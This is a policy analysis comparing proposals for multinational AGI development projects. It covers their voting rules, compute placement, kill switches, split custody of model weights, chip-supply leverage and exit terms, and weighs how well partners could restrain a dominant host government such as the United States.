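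The nine founders of Forethought's proposed project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to improve the chances of China joining later. The founders would pay in proportion to their shares, and a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would develop the AI under contract. Members would stop frontier training outside the project.

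| Holder | Share of the project | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Yes, but probably no seats on the board |
| Later investors | 23% | Governments only |

A country stays in good standing if it does not train very large models without permission and does not attack members. Half of the 10 percent would be divided equally among countries in good standing and half by population. Even India would get only about 0.9 percent if every country qualified, and only countries that provide more than 1 percent of the investment get board seats.

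Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would include which company builds the AI, what rules it must follow, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. These would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The United States could block any major decision by itself. The other members could stop a decision that it supported in two ways:

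- They could outvote it with more than a third of the votes. The other eight founders have 15 percent, so they would need over 18 points from the remaining 33. Those 33 points alone would fall just short.
- Any four founders could refuse their agreement. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could do this together, even if they held only 7.5 percent of the votes between them.

The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the founders' right to refuse, which would be a check on the United States. Under the draft, the other eight founders couldn't block anything without help from later investors. If each group in the table voted together and governments bought all 23 percent, the United States would have 60 percent of the voting power by Banzhaf's measure. The other founders and the later investors would have 20 percent each, and the countries in good standing would have none.

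The draft also doesn't specify how to count shares that carry no votes. The project would sell the 23 percent in stages, and companies could buy some of it without getting votes. Until a government bought some of these shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that carried votes, or 67.5 percent. If the two-thirds rule counted only those points, the United States could make every major decision alone at the start, when the project would choose its developer and the AI's basic rules. Restoring the founders' right to refuse would prevent this.

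Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founding country a part, so that using the weights required the agreement of six founding countries.

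The draft has no withdrawal clause. A country that left would presumably lose its influence and the right to buy the best chips, which the draft reserves for members. If it then trained a very large model of its own, the members would cut it out of AI-related trade. If the United States left, it would lose its partners' money and perhaps their chipmaking equipment, but half the data centres would still be on its territory.

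Like Intelsat's first agreement, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The American lead in satellites was likely to shrink, but AGI might greatly increase the advantage of whoever controlled it, and the other partners would then have a weaker position in the renegotiation.

### A project without the United States

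Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers, which they call AI bridge powers, jointly build their own frontier models. They argue that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind by not using them. Members would contribute money, computers, data and staff, possibly in proportions similar to those at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

The blueprint would have appointed leaders make decisions quickly under the members' oversight, and would let the founders decide how to share the models. The blueprint has no exit terms, and no voting rule to settle whether a large contributor such as Germany could outvote several small ones.

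The computers would sit at a few main sites in member countries. The partnership might rent compute at first but would try to avoid machines in non-member countries or owned by foreign companies. A member that left could keep the data centres on its own territory, though it might lose access to the shared models. The other members would lose the use of the chips there, so leaving would hurt both sides. This arrangement is more equal than having a single country host everything.

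It is harder to tell whether the partners could afford a joint project. The European Union plans to have five large computing sites by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips. Their combined chip count would be less than a third of the number of H100 equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, although many of the new chips would be more powerful than an H100. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. They acknowledge that these figures are for single projects and that a leading developer may undertake several in a year.

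The blueprint therefore relies partly on better methods and on talent. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left long ago for American companies, many of whom may not want to return. The partnership might still be worthwhile even if its models were somewhat behind the frontier, because members would be less exposed if a foreign supplier cut them off.

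American companies sell much of the advanced hardware a rival project would need. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, and it exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Washington could use similar rules to slow such a project, or threaten to.

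### A US-led partnership with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI and chip companies. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries. Governments, companies and large investors would share the cost. The partners would begin with a pilot project, ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one frontier model. If the pilot succeeded, they would build larger clusters and eventually absorb competing private and national projects.

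Belfield considers having the partner countries decide by consensus, by one vote each, or by votes weighted by contribution. Any of these could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects the US government to make the decisions after informing and consulting the others. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different amounts for different levels of access and the United States benefited most.

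The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Approved organisations in each country might receive copies of the finished model to adapt and run. Allies could withdraw at any time, which Belfield thinks would lead the United States to keep most of them reasonably satisfied.

That threat would be strongest before the allies had paid. An ally that left after helping to build a data centre in Texas could hardly take its share of the chips home, which creates a hold-up problem. The allies could protect themselves by paying separately for each new generation of chips, which would fit Belfield's gradual expansion. They would never have a veto, whereas Britain at least had, and later lost, a written right of consent over the atomic bomb.

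Belfield ranks the partnership ahead of private and purely national projects for legitimacy and safety, but last for feasibility. He excludes China because he thinks a joint American–Chinese project would be neither feasible nor desirable.

### A joint US–China laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the U.S. and Chinese governments merge two of their leading AI companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and put their AI investment into the new laboratory. It would train one basic model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also divide the compute for running AI roughly equally, since a country with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies.

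Goldstein and Salib argue that a model, unlike a missile, costs almost nothing to copy. If two countries always had the best model, neither would gain a decisive advantage by racing. A promise to share models wouldn't be enough, because either country could keep a better one secret. They think a shared laboratory with the best researchers and the most compute would solve this, since a secret project couldn't keep up.

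The joint laboratory would solve the problem only if both governments committed most of their resources to it. A country that held back many of its chips could use them to run a secret project with everything its researchers had learned at the laboratory. The United States would also find it hard to accept dividing the chips. If the two countries pooled all the compute in the national estimates given earlier and split it equally, China's share would triple and the American share would shrink.

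The proposal doesn't say how the two governments would vote, who would hold the model files or how either could leave. If each government had a copy of the files, either could leave and lose only future improvements. Leaving would be easier for the United States because it has more chips. If the files stayed in one country, the other would have to trust its rival to keep sharing them.

So far, President Trump and President Xi have agreed to a new dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Their governments discussed AI shortly before the two leaders met in Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House announced that the new dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence"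 is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such discussions would come closer to joint safety work, though comparing testing methods is much less sensitive than giving a rival access to an unreleased model.

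After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In China's account, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, which is a vaguer commitment (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weak source, reports a broader agreement on guardrails, but it is unclear what they would require. In late November, it was also unclear whether the dialogue had held a formal first session.

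The two governments haven't announced any shared money, chips or models, so either could leave and lose little more than a source of warnings. A joint laboratory would require the United States to reverse its policy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides still had major disputes over AI chips and export controls. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

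### Shares in a company instead of votes between states

Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. This could start without a treaty, and investors would provide the money. Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly fits this model. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 brought it closer.

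Owning shares wouldn't necessarily give a foreign government much control. Bostrom suggests a possible limit of 20 percent for any one country and several classes of shares, with between 1 and 1,000 votes per share. If 99 of 100 shares had one vote each and the other had 1,000, a government that owned 20 of the one-vote shares would receive a fifth of the profits but cast only 1.8 percent of the votes.

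The company's home government could still block a product or stop development. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom trusts property law more than a new international body, because courts and investors already know how it works. Wide ownership would also give rich and powerful people, including Americans, a reason to defend the company's independence. But he accepts that a company with enormous profits and military importance would be a tempting target for any government.

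A dissatisfied investor could sell its shares, which is easier than leaving a treaty. But the shares might be worth very little if it was selling because the United States had just seized the company.

### Can votes restrain whoever holds the data centres?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks what would stop a centralised project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power". Mainly because of this danger, it concludes that merging Western AI projects would probably do more harm than good, though this conclusion is very uncertain. A host government could get around the rules without openly breaking them, by delaying its partners' access or claiming a security emergency.

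The proposals contain three kinds of remedy. Some of what they require already exists, but most of the parts that would directly restrain a host do not.

| Remedy | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed compute | Data centres in many countries and small experiments in training a model across several sites | A frontier project divided among governments, with kill switches for the partners |
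| Divided custody of model files | Ways to split an encryption key among several holders | A frontier model that its host can run but not copy, and chips that need several governments' approval |
| Control over supplies | Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian chip factories, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia | An agreement to withhold these supplies if the host breaks its promises |

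If the United States took over the data centres on its territory, the other founders in Forethought's plan would still have half of the project's chips. But they would have to keep working together, while the United States could also use chips that its companies had bought for other purposes. Spreading the chips across sites also slows training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites, and warns that several sites would be harder to secure and monitor than one.

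The kill switches would let partners disable data centres they didn't host, but Forethought doesn't say how many founders would have to agree to use them. If one were enough, New Zealand could shut down the whole project, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. If all nine had to agree, the United States could veto any use of the switches against it. Bostrom mentions a middle option, in which a set number of partners could disable the hardware together. Even then, technicians at the site might disconnect the switch. Governments would also hesitate to disable computers that their own economies relied on.

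Dividing an encryption key so that any six of nine holders can use it together is an established technique. But chips have to work with the decrypted weights when they run the model, and whoever has physical possession of the machines might copy the weights then. Founders who agreed to one deployment could then lose their say over every later use, unless the hardware kept the weights secret even from its owner. That hardware would have to withstand a determined government with plenty of time and money.

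Belfield describes another safeguard, in which chips wouldn't start a training run until every participating government had approved it electronically. This would give each government a veto that didn't depend on the host's goodwill. When he wrote in 2024, engineers were still developing the necessary features, and manufacturers would have to build them into new chips. This safeguard also wouldn't stop a host from using a model it had already trained.

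Partners with less compute and capital can already offset that disadvantage through their control over supplies. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan and companies in South Korea and Japan do much of the manufacturing. Countries could also close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. Electricity provides less leverage, because a country can cut power only to data centres that depend on its supply.

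An embargo on chips would harm the project only gradually, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running and the United States would lose only new ones. If the project had planned to double its compute every year, a complete embargo would leave it with half the planned compute after one year and a quarter after two. That would be very damaging to a long project, but the damage might come too late if the United States already had AGI.

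The suppliers also depend on the United States. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on it for defence against China, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could replace that protection. In Forethought's plan, Taiwan wouldn't have the veto over major decisions that founders would have. Each supplier would lose sales by joining an embargo, so it might hope that the others would impose one without it.

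Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close, because countries outside the project might then fear losing all influence. The threats also might not need to be very convincing if the partners asked for little, since the United States would still control most decisions.

The partners could gain more by using their leverage before the data centres were built. The Netherlands and South Korea, for example, could refuse to supply the project unless its chips required several governments' approval for each training run. They would still need the cooperation of Nvidia and other American companies, which design most of those chips.
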